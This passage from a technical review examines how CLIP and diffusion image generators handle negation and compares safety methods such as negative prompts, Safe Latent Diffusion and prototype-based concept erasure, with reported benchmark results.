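The exact scores are less certain than the pattern. The appendix to the NegBench paper lists 16% for OpenAI's CLIP on the COCO questions, and Kim and colleagues later measured 24%. The questions exist in a template version and a paraphrased version, which may explain the difference. The main text of the NegBench paper reports no benefit from larger models, but in the appendix the largest CLIP model does best on COCO, with 32%. All of these scores are too low for a filter to rely on.

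LLaVA, which connects CLIP's image encoder to a language model, did much better on the same questions. So the image embeddings seem to contain the necessary information, and the problem is mainly how CLIP represents the text and compares it with the image. But LLaVA can't simply replace CLIP in a similarity filter, because it processes each image together with the text and answers in words.

### A direction for negation

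NegBench's other main task is image search with captions such as "a beach with no people". Sammani and colleagues object that the usual way of scoring such searches cannot show whether a model understands negation. Only one picture counts as correct for each caption, although many others may fit. A model can also improve its score by matching the rest of the caption better.

They replaced this scoring with two questions to a vision-language model, Qwen3-VL: whether the picture matches the rest of the description, and whether the excluded object is present. CLIP's first result matched the rest of the description in 47.2% of searches, and in 40.3% it also lacked the excluded object, so about 85% of the matching pictures lacked it. This doesn't show that CLIP understood the negation. Kim and colleagues note about such tests that the excluded object rarely appears beside the wanted one in an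 ordinary collection, so a model that ignores "no" will also do well. The dispute is about searches and doesn't affect the multiple-choice results.

Sammani and colleagues also found that CLIP's text encoder does register negation internally. They had a language model write negated versions of 4,000 COCO captions, then trained a linear classifier to distinguish the originals from the negated versions using the encoder's internal vectors. At the fourth layer, the classifier was right at least 99% of the time. Earlier, *How and where does CLIP process negation?* (Quantmeyer, Mosteiro and Gatt, 2024) traced the effect of "no" through the encoder, with results that agree. The effect stayed at the word's own position in the first layers, then moved around the fourth layer to the end of the text, where CLIP forms its summary.

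A classifier can tell two embeddings apart even when they are almost identical. In the invented example, "violence" and "no violence" have a similarity of 0.98, yet the third entry separates them perfectly. The embeddings contain the negation, but it has little influence on how they compare with pictures.

The classifier's weights define a direction w that points from plain captions towards negated ones. When a query contains a negation, the program shifts the internal vector h along this direction at every layer:

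h′ = (1 − α) · h + α · ‖h‖ · w / ‖w‖

The best strength α was 0.13, and larger shifts damaged the rest of the meaning. On 900 short test queries, the share of searches whose first result was right rose from 44.9% to 54.3%. A version of CLIP retrained on millions of negated captions reached 53.1%, but it scored slightly higher than the shift method with two smaller judge models. A further test on unusual scenes, such as a giraffe that is not outdoors, showed an increase from 60% to 80%, but this was a difference of only two queries out of ten. The method's limits are also unclear, since the program adds the same vector whatever the query excludes.

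### Retraining with negated captions

Alhamoud and colleagues supplied the captions that ordinary training data lack. They had a language model write about 70 million captions mentioning absent objects, after an object detector had checked that the objects were absent. Retraining on these captions raised CLIP's score on the COCO questions from 39.2% to 54.4%. For searches with negation, the best retrained version found the right picture among its first five results in 57.8% of cases, up from 48.0%. But training on the same pictures with their original captions gave 54.5%, so about two thirds of the search gain did not depend on the new captions.

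Park and colleagues retrained only the text encoder, using 229,000 pairs, and called the result NegationCLIP. Because the image encoder stays the same, the new text encoder can replace the old one in Stable Diffusion 1.4 without further training. They tried this with 107 prompts such as "a dog not running". The share of pictures that showed the subject without the excluded feature rose from 29.5% to 44.9%, so more than half still failed.

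A high score can also come from a shortcut. ConCLIP, an earlier retrained model, reaches 99.7% on the CC-Neg test, but the negated caption in that test is always wrong, so a model can pass by avoiding every caption that contains "no". ConCLIP seems to do roughly this, since Alhamoud and colleagues found that it places negated captions at nearly the same point whatever they deny. On NegRefCOCOg, a test by Park and colleagues in which the negated text is true of one of two image regions, ConCLIP scored 55.2% and unmodified CLIP scored 57.7%, where guessing would give 50%.

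*Omni-NegCLIP* (Xu, 2026) therefore trained a model on both false denials of visible objects and true denials of absent ones. The model scored almost as high as ConCLIP on CC-Neg and reached 64.6% on NegRefCOCOg, which is still much closer to guessing than to reliable performance.

### Moving the "not" into the arithmetic

The remaining methods do not rely on the text encoder to represent negation. They identify the content to exclude, embed it under its ordinary name, and handle the exclusion in the program.

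*SpaceVLM* (Kazemi Ranjbar, Alhamoud and Ghassemi, 2025) uses a language model to split "a dog but not on grass" into two affirmative phrases, then calculates a direction that is close to the first phrase and outside a fixed angle around the second. The researchers justify this with a proof that no single vector has clearly positive similarity to all pictures without cats, because those pictures are too varied. They conclude that no single vector can represent "not a cat", but the vector exactly opposite to "cat" would rank pictures without cats above pictures with cats just as reliably as "cat" ranks them the other way round. CLIP's text encoder doesn't place "not a cat" at that opposite vector, but a program can calculate it by reversing the sign of the "cat" vector.

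*Not Just What's There* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) leaves CLIP unchanged and adds two small networks. One extracts a vector for the denied content from the caption. The other sets how much of that vector's similarity to the picture to subtract from the score, which is more for "no" than for "may not be". The method scored 96.6% on CC-Neg but only 34.5% on NegBench's COCO questions. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet classification fell only slightly, from 53.9% to 53.3%.

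The method of Kim and colleagues needs no training. It first removes the direction of the excluded concept from the text embedding, then subtracts a separate penalty if the picture appears to contain that concept:

score = t · f(i) − w · p(i)

Here t is the corrected text embedding, f(i) is the picture's embedding, p(i) is the evidence that the excluded concept is present, and w is the weight of the penalty. The program calculates p(i) by comparing the picture's similarity to the excluded concept with its similarity to the wanted concepts, because some pictures score high with almost any phrase.

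Removing the direction alone raised the result on the COCO questions from 24.4% to 70.0%, and adding the penalty raised it to 79.5%. The penalty also helped in a harder search test, where many pictures contained both the wanted and the excluded object. In that test, CLIP's ranking score was 63.2 out of 100, compared with 73.2 for removal alone and 82.8 for the full method.

The table compares the main approaches. The tests differ, so only the two columns within a row are comparable.

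| Source | Change to CLIP | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alhamoud and colleagues | Retraining on negated captions | NegBench questions, COCO | 39.2% | 54.4% |
| Park and colleagues | Retrained text encoder | NegRefCOCOg | 57.7% | 64.1% |
| Xu | Retrained early layers of the text encoder | NegRefCOCOg | 57.7% | 64.6% |
| Sammani and colleagues | Shift along the negation direction | Short queries, first result right | 44.9% | 54.3% |
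| Kazemi Ranjbar and colleagues | Two affirmative phrases combined | Negated COCO search, first result right | 25.0% | 29.9% |
| Kim and colleagues | Direction removed, separate penalty | NegBench questions, COCO | 24.4% | 79.5% |

The method in the fifth row closed the whole gap between searches with and without negation, since CLIP finds the right picture first in only 29.8% of searches that contain no negation. The queries in these tests mostly exclude visible things such as forks and dogs. Xiao and colleagues note that current methods still have trouble with non-visual negations such as "not authentic", and "not harmful" may well be one.

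Newer image generators do not handle "no" reliably either. Gautam, Bharati and colleagues (2026), in *T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts*, gave generators pairs of prompts, one asking for an object and one excluding it, as in "a desk without a lamp". Other models then estimated how clearly the object appeared in each picture, from 0 to 1. The difference between the two estimates would be close to 1 for a perfect generator. It was at most 0.038 for FLUX.2, Qwen-Image-2512 and Stable Diffusion 3.5, and about 0.09 for GPT-Image-1.5 and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image. These figures probably exaggerate the failure, because in many pairs the object scored too low even when the prompt asked for it. Still, FLUX.2 evidently does not handle negation reliably even though it receives its prompts through a language model.

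Practical systems therefore name the forbidden content affirmatively, and the program excludes it by applying a filter's threshold or subtracting a negative prompt. Researchers who study negation do the same. Alhamoud and colleagues put an object's name in the negative prompt to make test pictures without that object, and Gautam and colleagues used only affirmative descriptions to check the generated pictures. Entering "no violence" as a negative prompt would probably subtract much the same thing as entering "violence".

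## Subtracting a phrase during generation: negative prompts and safety guidance

A negative prompt acts while the picture is being generated, whereas a filter withholds the whole picture. Someone who enters "weapon" as the negative prompt still gets a picture, ideally one without a weapon.

### The formula and its side effect

The negative prompt takes the place of the empty text in the guidance formula:

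ε̂ = ε(zₜ, n) + s · [ε(zₜ, c) − ε(zₜ, n)]

Here n is the embedding of the negative prompt, c the embedding of the ordinary prompt and s the guidance scale. Collecting the terms gives

ε̂ = s · ε(zₜ, c) − (s − 1) · ε(zₜ, n)

so the program multiplies the prediction for the ordinary prompt by s and subtracts the prediction for the negative prompt s − 1 times.

Real predictions have thousands of entries, but two are enough for an invented example. Suppose the first entry stands for a person in the picture and the second for a weapon. A prompt that asks for a person with a weapon gives (1.0, 0.6), the target phrase "weapon" gives (0.5, 0.9), and the empty text gives (0, 0). At s = 2, ordinary guidance produces (2.0, 1.2). With "weapon" as the negative prompt, the result is

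2 · (1.0, 0.6) − 1 · (0.5, 0.9) = (1.5, 0.3)

The weapon entry falls by three quarters, from 1.2 to 0.3. The person entry falls by a quarter, because the prediction for "weapon" also has a person component. A network would learn such a component if people were holding many of the weapons in its training pictures.

The scale s also determines how strongly the program subtracts the phrase. At the common value of 7.5, ordinary guidance gives (7.5, 4.5), and the negative prompt changes this to (4.25, −1.35). The person entry falls by 43%, and the weapon entry falls well below zero. In this formula, users cannot strengthen the prohibition without also making the picture follow the ordinary prompt more closely.

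The program also subtracts the phrase when the image would not have contained a weapon. For a prompt that mentions only a person, with the prediction (1.0, 0), the result at s = 2 is (1.5, −0.9) instead of (2.0, 0). The person entry again loses a quarter of its value.

Newer generators can use the same formula. Stable Diffusion 3.5 predicts a velocity, the direction in which the noisy picture should move, instead of the noise. In *VLM-Guided Adaptive Negative Prompting for Creative Generation*, Golan, Nitzan and colleagues (2025) replace the noise predictions in the formula with velocities and leave the rest unchanged.

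### When the subtraction takes effect

In *Understanding the Impact of Negative Prompts*, Ban, Wang and colleagues (2024) followed negative prompts through 30 generation steps in Stable Diffusion 2, using cross-attention maps, which show how strongly each word acts on each region of the picture. When the ordinary prompt asked for a woman with glasses, the word "glasses" acted on her head within the first four steps, but as a negative prompt it reached the right place only at the eighth step.

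The delay arises because the network makes two separate predictions from the same noisy picture, and the program combines them only afterwards. The network makes the prediction for "glasses" without using the other prompt, which mentions the woman, so it can locate her face only once the face is visible in the noisy picture.

To measure the delay, Ban and colleagues divided the strength of the negative word's map by the strength of the map for the most closely related word in the ordinary prompt, such as "woman" for "glasses". They used ten pairs of prompts and ten random starting points. The ratio peaked around step 5 for nouns. For adjectives it levelled off around step 10, because a word like "rusty" can't affect the coin it should describe until the coin has appeared. The tests covered only visible objects and properties, so they don't show when, or whether, a word like "harmful" would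 act on a region of the image.

Ban and colleagues propose that a negative prompt deletes an object when the predictions for the positive and negative prompts both come to contain it in the same place, so that the subtraction cancels it. In one successful case, the negative prompt reached the location of a potted plant between steps 4 and 7. In a failed case, it did not reach the object's location until step 8, when the object was nearly complete, and it changed only fine details.

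A negative prompt that stops too early can produce the object it names. One portrait contained no glasses when Ban and colleagues used no negative prompt, but glasses appeared when they subtracted "glasses" during the first three steps and then stopped. They call this reverse activation. They argue that subtracting an object's pattern from a plain background leaves a pattern of the same shape, which starts to shift the prediction for the ordinary prompt towards the object. The subtraction outweighs this shift while it continues. Once it stops, the object keeps forming because nothing opposes the shift and the predictions change very little from one step to the next (their cosine similarity reaches 0.995).

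An experiment with five pairs of prompts confirmed that a negative prompt makes the ordinary prediction shift towards the named object. Ban and colleagues show the full effect in only two pictures, so how often it occurs is unknown. A safety measure that subtracts its phrase until late in the process should avoid this problem, but one that acts only at the start might not.

### How often a named object disappears

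In a larger experiment, Ban and colleagues used 1,000 captions from each of six collections to generate pictures. GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can analyse pictures, listed the objects in each picture. The team then generated the picture again with one of these objects in the negative prompt. When the negative prompt was active at every step, the object disappeared in about 63% of cases according to GPT-4V and about 80% according to human judges.

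The caption of the results table labels these figures as results for a shorter version of the method, but it seems to have swapped two columns. The table also reports the shorter version's success as a fraction of the full version's, which averages 85% as judged by GPT-4V. Dividing 54.16% by 63.46% gives the same fraction, so the 54.16% probably belongs to the shorter version.

The shorter version subtracts the phrase only from step 5 to step 15. It removed the object in 54% of cases according to GPT-4V and 65% according to people. But it disturbed the rest of the picture less, and its result was closer to the original picture in 83% of comparisons according to GPT-4V and 88% according to people. Starting much later doesn't work, because the shapes are essentially fixed after step 11.

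These objects had plain names and were clearly visible, which should make them easier to remove than content covered by a category word. But the prompts were captions, and many probably mentioned the object that the negative prompt was meant to remove. Content that a prompt never asked for may be easier to suppress. Even so, a failure rate between 20% and 37% is too high for a safety measure that has to work alone.

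### Safe Latent Diffusion

Schramowski and colleagues designed their method, Safe Latent Diffusion or SLD, to suppress forbidden content while changing the picture as little as possible. Because the target phrase has its own prediction, the negative prompt stays free for the user. The guidance formula gains one term, γ:

ε̂ = ε(zₜ, ∅) + s · [ε(zₜ, c) − ε(zₜ, ∅) − γ]

γ = μ · [ε(zₜ, n) − ε(zₜ, ∅)]

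The bracket in the second line is the difference that the target phrase n makes to the prediction. The factor μ decides how much of it to subtract, and the program computes μ separately for every entry:

μ = min(1, κ · |ε(zₜ, c) − ε(zₜ, n)|) if ε(zₜ, c) − ε(zₜ, n) < λ, and otherwise 0

Here κ is the safety scale and λ is the threshold, which is meant to select the entries where the prompt leads towards forbidden content and leave the others unchanged.

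Suppose that for one entry the empty text gives 0.1, the prompt 0.3 and the target phrase 0.5, with κ = 1,000 and λ = 0.01. The prompt's value minus the phrase's is −0.2, which is below the threshold λ. Multiplying its size by κ gives 200, so μ stops at its upper limit of 1, and γ is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. With s = 7.5, the guided value is 0.1 + 7.5 × (0.2 − 0.4) = −1.4, compared with 1.6 without the safety term. If the prompt had given 0.5 and the phrase 0.3, the difference would have been 0.2, which is above λ, so the program would not have corrected the entry. With κ this large, any difference below λ whose size exceeds 0.001 sets μ to 1, so μ is nearly always 0 or 1.

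The threshold is a crude test because it depends on the sign of the difference. If the three values in the example were negative (−0.1, −0.3 and −0.5), the prompt would be related to the phrase in the same way, but the difference would be 0.2 and the program would make no correction.

The formula printed in both the preprint and the conference version by Schramowski and colleagues has "max" where the one above has "min". With "max", the factor could never fall below 1, and in the example it would be 200. According to the accompanying text, the factor is clipped to avoid damaging the picture, and a larger safety scale only sets more values to 1. Both statements fit "min". The code in diffusers, Hugging Face's open software library, also limits the factor to at most 1, as shown in *diffusers 源码解析(五十)*, an annotated copy in Chinese.

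The code in the copy also differs from the paper in the weakest of the method's four settings, with a safety scale of 20 instead of 200. The released version therefore corrects small differences less than the paper suggests.

Two more parameters control the timing. During a warm-up period at the start, the program calculates the safety term but does not apply it, which lets the general composition form first. Momentum adds a share m of a running average ν of earlier corrections:

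γₜ = μ · [ε(zₜ, n) − ε(zₜ, ∅)] + m · νₜ

νₜ₊₁ = β · νₜ + (1 − β) · γₜ

The constant β determines how slowly the average changes. The average builds up during the warm-up, so the safety term starts with a stronger correction for forbidden content that has formed by then. If the first part of γ stayed the same at every step, a momentum of m = 0.5 would eventually double the correction.

### The twenty-item phrase

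The target phrase lists 20 items, from "hate", "harassment" and "violence" through "nudity", "drug use" and "weapons" to "cruelty". Schramowski and colleagues modelled it on the content policies of image generators such as OpenAI's DALL-E. The released program puts "an image showing" in front of the list, according to Hugging Face's documentation page *Safe Stable Diffusion*. Users can read and edit the phrase, and the program returns it with every picture. This is more open than Stable Diffusion's filter, which stored only vectors. Hugging Face no longer maintains the program, though it still runs.

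The whole list is one text, so the network makes a single prediction for it at each step, and that prediction has to cover theft as well as nudity. In *When Safety Collides*, Xiang (2026) computed a separate direction for each harmful category by subtracting the prediction for the prompt from the prediction for the category. The directions diverged at every step examined, for prompts about sexual content as well as violence. Xiang compared them after reducing them to the three dimensions in which they vary most, which tends to emphasise differences. Still, a direction that leads away from one category evidently may not lead away from another, so a combined phrase can only give a compromise.

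### Results on the I2P prompts

Schramowski and colleagues generated ten pictures for every I2P prompt with Stable Diffusion 1.4. They compared SLD's four settings against a negative prompt containing the same target phrase. The table's last column shows the share of pictures that at least one of the two detectors, Q16 and NudeNet, flagged as inappropriate.

| Measure | Warm-up steps | Safety scale κ | Threshold λ | Momentum m | Flagged pictures |
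|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | – | 39% |
| Negative prompt | – | – | – | – | 18% |
| SLD, weak | 15 | 200 | 0 | 0 | 29% |
| SLD, medium | 10 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.3 | 19% |
| SLD, strong | 7 | 2,000 | 0.025 | 0.5 | 13% |
| SLD, maximum | 0 | 5,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 9% |

The paper concludes that negative prompts mitigate less well than SLD, but this holds only for SLD's strong and maximum settings. The medium setting did about as well as the negative prompt, and the weak setting did much worse. The milder settings have the advantage of staying closer to the original picture.

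Timing may partly explain the weak setting's result. Its warm-up lasts 15 of about 50 steps, which corresponds to step 9 of the 30 that Ban and colleagues used. By then, a negative prompt for a noun is past its peak. The comparison is rough because the two teams used different methods and different versions of Stable Diffusion.

SLD's maximum setting is close to an ordinary negative prompt. It has no warm-up, and almost every entry passes its threshold, so μ is 1 nearly everywhere. The bracket in the guidance formula then reduces to ε(zₜ, c) − ε(zₜ, n), as with a negative prompt, and the two methods differ only in their starting point and momentum. Schramowski and colleagues observed that they often change pictures to a similar extent. The maximum setting still left only half as many flagged pictures as the negative prompt, possibly because of momentum.

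The settings also differ in how much of the prohibited content they remove. The weak one usually removed superficial blood splatters but not severe injuries, and it could leave nudity in oil paintings while suppressing it in pornographic pictures. In one example with a nude figure, the medium setting added a bikini, and the stronger ones added something closer to a dress. Schramowski and colleagues think the user should choose the setting, since an artist and a four-year-old child have different needs. The phrase was the same in every case, so its wording didn't determine whether a nude in an oil painting counted as forbidden.

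Violent content was harder to suppress than sexual content. The maximum setting reduced the share of flagged pictures from 35% to 6% for the sexual prompts and from 43% to 14% for the violent ones. The negative prompt reduced it to 12% and 24%, respectively.

Some of the remaining flagged images are false alarms. Schramowski and colleagues estimate the detectors' false-positive rate at about 9%, roughly the share flagged at the maximum setting, because they assume that most of the images flagged there are harmless. If they are right and the detectors miss nothing, the true shares of harmful images would be about 33% without protection, 10% with the negative prompt and 4% with the strong setting. However, the estimate is partly circular because it assumes that the maximum setting works almost perfectly.

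Some batches are also much worse than the averages. Schramowski and colleagues estimated the share of flagged pictures in the worst batch when a user makes one batch for each of 25 I2P prompts. It was 96% without protection, 72% with the strong setting and 60% with the maximum setting. False alarms inflate these figures too, because the worst of 25 batches is likely to be one where the detectors made many errors.

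Another reason for caution is that the test overlaps with the target phrase. Of the phrase's 20 items, 14 are also among the keywords the same team used to find the I2P prompts, including "suffering", "bodily fluids" and "vandalism". A phrase is likely to do better on content found by searching for its own words than on forbidden content in general.

Safety guidance also reduced nudity in an experiment where Schramowski and colleagues paired the adjectives for 50 countries with the word "body" and generated 100 pictures for each. Without protection, 35% of all the pictures showed explicit nudity, and for Japan the figure was over 75%. They trace this to the training data, in which pictures close to "japanese body" were mostly explicit. The strong setting lowered the overall share to about 9% and Japan's to 12%. Countries with more nudity without safety guidance still tended to have more with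 it, with a rank correlation of 0.52.

The phrase also worked in Stable Diffusion 2.0, which has a different text encoder. The share of flagged pictures fell from 40% to 13% with the strong setting and to 10% with the maximum one. Its developers had removed sexual pictures from the training data, but 29% of the pictures generated for sexual prompts were still flagged. SLD's maximum setting reduced that to 5%. Schramowski and colleagues warn against removing all such material from training, since SLD relies on what the generator has learned about it. Here, though, filtering the data and subtracting the phrase worked better together than either did alone.

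SLD had a small effect on ordinary pictures. Schramowski and colleagues found that FID, a standard measure of how much generated pictures differ from real photographs (lower is better), rose from 14.4 without SLD to 18.8 with the maximum setting. In a user study, people rated the SLD picture at least as good as the original in 62% to 64% of comparisons, depending on the setting. The prompts came from general collections, so we can infer little from these results about how SLD affects permitted pictures on subjects close to the target phrase.

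### Adapting the subtraction to the picture

An ordinary negative prompt pushes equally hard whether or not the forbidden content is appearing. SLD's threshold was an early attempt to change this, entry by entry. *Concept Removal Guidance* (2026) describes a method that first estimates how far the unwanted concept is present and then sets the strength of the subtraction. The estimate comes from the generator's own predictions, without a separate classifier:

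presence = KL(p(x | c) ‖ p(x)) − KL(p(x | c) ‖ p(x | n))

KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The first term is large when the pictures for the prompt c differ clearly from pictures made without a prompt. The second is small when the pictures for c resemble those for the negative prompt n. A high score therefore means that the prompt has a clear effect, similar to that of the forbidden phrase.

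A simplified version can replace the two divergences with squared distances between predictions. In the invented example, the prediction for a person with a weapon has a squared distance of 1.36 from the empty text and 0.34 from "weapon", so the score is 1.02. For a person alone, the distances are 1.00 and 1.06, so the score is −0.06. A program using these scores would subtract strongly in the first case and hardly at all in the second, which would keep the person in the harmless picture. The score will still be low for content that the network does not associate with the phrase.

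The negative prompt can also vary with the request. Cai and colleagues prepare several negative prompts for a broad concept, use the one closest to the user's prompt, and subtract nothing if none is close enough. Their program chooses using only the user's prompt, so a harmless-sounding prompt may not trigger any subtraction even if the picture turns out violent.

*Detect and Guide* (Li, 2025) uses attention maps to find the region of the picture where unsafe content is forming and applies SLD-style guidance only there. It has a separate embedding for each concept, so it can handle nudity, blood and weapons in the same picture without compressing them into one phrase. Each new concept requires three labelled pictures.

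Golan and colleagues use a vision-language model to write the negative prompt during generation, with the aim of making pictures more original rather than safer. At each step, the program estimates what the finished picture would look like, the vision-language model names the main object in it, and the program adds that name to a growing negative prompt. For example, a request for a new type of pet tends to produce a cat, so the program adds "cat" to the negative prompt and steers away from it, then does the same with the next familiar animal that appears.

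The comparisons with fixed lists are still relevant to safety. Lists of 10, 15 or 28 items that GPT-4o wrote in advance gave less original results than the adaptive method, as did a list that the adaptive method had collected for another picture from the same prompt. Even the list from the same picture worked less well when the program applied all of it from the start. A negative prompt thus seems to work best when it names what is appearing in the picture at that moment. SLD uses the same list for every picture and every step. It is uncertain whether the adaptive method's advantage carries over to forbidden content, because the tests measured originality and not whether a given object was absent.

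With a small vision-language model, generating a picture in Stable Diffusion 3.5 took 35 seconds instead of 22. Golan and colleagues could ask the vision-language model which fruit or animal the picture showed, but a developer building a safety version would have to ask whether it showed anything violent or harmful. The vague word would then be in the question instead of the negative prompt, and the result would depend on how the vision-language model interpreted it.

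*Training-Free Safe Denoisers for Safe Use of Diffusion Models* presents a way to steer generation away from a set of example images, instead of a phrase, without retraining the generator. The examples, such as unsafe images or copyrighted works, can show content that is hard to name, but the developer has to collect them.

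## What broad and vague words cover: from "Pikachu" to "violence" to "harmful"

Short phrases work well for naming Pikachu but badly for naming harmful content, for several reasons that may need different remedies. A word can be broad, meaning that its instances look unlike one another. It can be vague, with borderline cases that even someone who knew all the facts could not settle. Whether it applies may depend on context, such as who made a picture and who will see it. It can also be evaluative, meaning that people use it to judge a thing as well as to describe it.

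### Four pictures

Four examples help distinguish these properties: a photograph of surgery, a war photograph of a dead soldier, a classical painting of a nude, and a cartoon in which a mouse hits a cat with a hammer.

"Violence" is a broad word. Many people would apply it to both the war photograph and the cartoon, though the two share almost no colours, shapes or objects. The operation, with its blood and open wound, looks much more like the war photograph, but few people would call the operation violence.

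The cartoon is also a borderline case. Nobody bleeds, and the cat is on its feet again a moment later. No more information about the cartoon could settle whether it counts as violence. "Nudity" is similarly unclear when a painter drapes a cloth over part of the figure. A threshold turns such cases into a yes or a no, but the developer has to decide where to set it.

Context often determines whether anyone would want to forbid a picture. A photograph of an operation belongs in a surgical textbook but perhaps not in an app for small children. Museums display nudes. A war photograph could illustrate a news report or a leaflet that celebrates the killing. A similarity filter computes the embedding f(x) from the picture alone, so it gives the same photograph the same score wherever it appears.

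Two editors could agree on every detail of the war photograph and where it will appear but still disagree about whether it is harmful. One is concerned for the soldier's family, while the other thinks readers ought to know what the war is like. Showing them more pictures would not resolve the disagreement, because they differ in what they value.

| Word | Unlike instances | Borderline cases | Depends on context | Expresses a judgment |
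|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Pikachu" | Few | Few | Hardly | No |
| "nudity" | Some | Many | Hardly | No |
| "violence" | Many | Many | Partly | Partly |
| "harmful" | Many | Many | Yes | Yes |

"Harmful" has all four properties. *UnsafeBench* (2024), a test set for image classifiers, uses 11 categories of unsafe picture from OpenAI's content policy, including hate, self-harm, deception and spam. Harm also comes in degrees, depends on the viewer, and is by definition bad. It happens to people, often long after the picture was made, and the picture need not show it. For example, a forged screenshot can do harm while looking exactly like a genuine one.

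Measurements of how people judge pictures support this. Crone, Bode and colleagues (2018), in *The Socio-Moral Image Database (SMID)*, collected ratings of 2,941 photographs on several five-point scales. They estimated how much of the variation in individual ratings came from the photographs rather than from other sources, such as differences between raters. The photographs accounted for between 40% and 60% of the variation on a scale from immoral to moral. They accounted for less than 40% on a scale of how much a picture brought care or harm to mind, which still had the most agreement of the five moral values tested. Averages over about 35 raters were reliable, however, so there is a stable average opinion even where individuals differ.

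Written policies differ as well. In *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026) had people label the same 62 pairs of pictures under five policies. The share labelled unsafe ranged from 0% under the most permissive policy to 59% under the strictest, which forbids even a couple's embrace. Those two policies are deliberately extreme, but ordinary policies differ too. *ShieldGemma 2* (2025), which presents a Google moderation model, describes relabelling *UnsafeBench*'s pictures of sexual content, violence and self-harm under Google's own policies, after which far fewer counted as unsafe.

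### Why one vector may cover only part of a concept

A text encoder turns a phrase into one vector, but pictures of a broad concept may form several clusters in the embedding space. If the vector is close to only some of those clusters, a measure that relies on it will cover only part of the concept.

Suppose a concept has k clusters whose centres are all at right angles to one another. The squares of a vector's cosine similarities to these centres add up to at most 1, so the lowest similarity cannot exceed 1/√k. With three clusters, such as bloodshed, gunfights and riots, the highest similarity a vector can have to all three at once is about 0.58. If its similarity to bloodshed is 0.90, its similarities to the other two cannot both exceed 0.31.

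Real picture embeddings are not at right angles. In the sample from *Mind the Gap*, pairs of pictures had an average similarity of 0.47, so a vector in the middle can be fairly close to every cluster. But it is then close to unrelated pictures too. If all clusters have similarity ρ with one another and with an unrelated picture, the middle vector's similarities are

with each cluster: a = √((1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k)

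with the unrelated picture: ρ / a

The table shows the result for ρ = 0.47.

| Number of clusters | Similarity to each cluster | Similarity to an unrelated picture | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.22 |
| 16 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.05 |

With 16 clusters, even a small variation within a cluster would make forbidden and permitted pictures overlap.

The weak point of this calculation is its assumption that the clusters share nothing that unrelated pictures lack. If all violent pictures had some component in common, a vector along that component could separate them from everything else, however many clusters they formed. Only experiments can show whether such a component exists for a given concept, and whether the embedding of the concept's word points along it.

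### Building prototypes from paired pictures

Cai and colleagues argue that earlier erasure methods fail on broad concepts because they represent each concept with a single signal. In their example pictures, two of these methods, SAFREE and TRCE (which retrains the generator), removed bloodshed but left gunfights and riots.

Their own method represents a broad concept with 16 vectors, called prototypes. It starts with 400 prompts that contain the concept and a counterpart to each that omits it. In their example for sexual content, a couple in a dressing room appears as a nude silhouette in one prompt and in casual clothing in the other. The generator makes four pictures from each prompt, using the same random starting points for both versions. The program then computes the CLIP embeddings of all the pictures and subtracts each embedding of a picture without the concept from each embedding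 of a matching picture with it:

d = f(x with the concept) − f(x without it)

This gives 16 differences for each pair of prompts, or 6,400 in all. Subtraction cancels most of what the two pictures share, such as the dressing room, and leaves the change the concept makes. K-means clustering sorts the differences into 16 groups, and the average of each group becomes a prototype.

The generator takes text, so the program has to find a text version of each prototype. It starts with a random sequence of word vectors and adjusts them over 2,000 rounds until CLIP's text encoder turns the sequence into an embedding that points in nearly the same direction as the prototype. The sequence doesn't correspond to actual words, but the generator can use it as a negative prompt.

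The table gives the share of pictures that Q16 flagged for the I2P prompts. Cai and colleagues took the ESD figures from the TRCE paper, so the settings may not match exactly.

| Method | Violence | Sexual | Shocking | Illegal activity | All seven categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 40.1% | 54.5% | 42.1% | 19.4% | 35.6% |
| ESD | 6.3% | 16.4% | 16.1% | 16.7% | 12.2% |
| SAFREE | 9.6% | 5.3% | 13.7% | 10.9% | 8.8% |
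| TRCE | 6.2% | 1.7% | 8.2% | 3.4% | 5.7% |
| Prototypes | 5.8% | 1.7% | 10.1% | 5.5% | 5.2% |

Prototypes did best overall, but only by half a percentage point over TRCE, which did better on shocking content and illegal activity. The two were almost equal even on violence, where one would expect a larger difference if TRCE regularly missed gunfights and riots. The I2P prompts may produce few such scenes, or Q16 may not flag them. The claim that earlier methods miss whole kinds of violence therefore depends mostly on the example pictures.

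### One prototype or many

Methods differ in more than the number of vectors they use, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of using several. Cai and colleagues therefore varied the number of prototypes in their own method from 1 to 128 and kept the rest the same. They did this for sexual content, with NudeNet as the detector, and for shocking content, with Q16.

For both concepts, the share of flagged pictures fell as the number of prototypes rose from 1 to 16, but the pictures also matched their prompts less well. With 32 or more prototypes, the match improved again and the share of flagged pictures stayed low. Cai and colleagues chose 16 for broad concepts, although their description suggests that 32 may work at least as well. They used two for a cartoon character and one for an artist's style.

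This is better evidence that one vector is too few for a broad concept, but it has another possible explanation. The program subtracts only the prototype closest to the user's prompt, and only if their similarity exceeds a threshold. With more prototypes, the closest one is more likely to exceed the threshold, so the program subtracts something more often. Some of the improvement may come from subtracting more often, which would also help explain the poorer match with the prompts. The experiment also does not test a word such as "sexual", because a single prototype is the average of thousands of picture differences.

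Cai and colleagues also interpreted each prototype by finding the closest words in CLIP's vocabulary. Five of the 16 prototypes for "illegal activity" concern graffiti and street art. The researchers attribute this to the generator's training data, since people online often associate graffiti with vandalism. Other prototypes concern drug dealing, gambling, locks and chains, but none clearly represents fraud or tax evasion, which are illegal but hard to photograph.

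The appendix lists 12 prototypes for "violence". Only one has blood and gore as its closest words, while three concern protests, riots and sieges. Others are closest to words such as "stadiums" and "kickoff", "bartender" and "waitress", or "sidewalks". None has a word for a gun among its four closest words, even though gunfights were an example of what earlier methods missed. Three of the "hate" prototypes have American patriotic terms, including the names of national soccer teams. These lists are only a rough guide, because the similarities are mostly below 0.2 and Cai and colleagues supplied the interpretations themselves.

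The choice of prompts also matters, because the pictures came from prompts written with templates for each concept, and a kind of violence that those prompts never evoked could not form a cluster. With prototypes, what counts as "violence" therefore depends on which 400 prompts represent it. A set of prompts is easier to inspect and correct than the position of a word in an embedding space, but someone still has to think of each kind of violence to include, such as riots.

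### Concepts that depend on a combination of features

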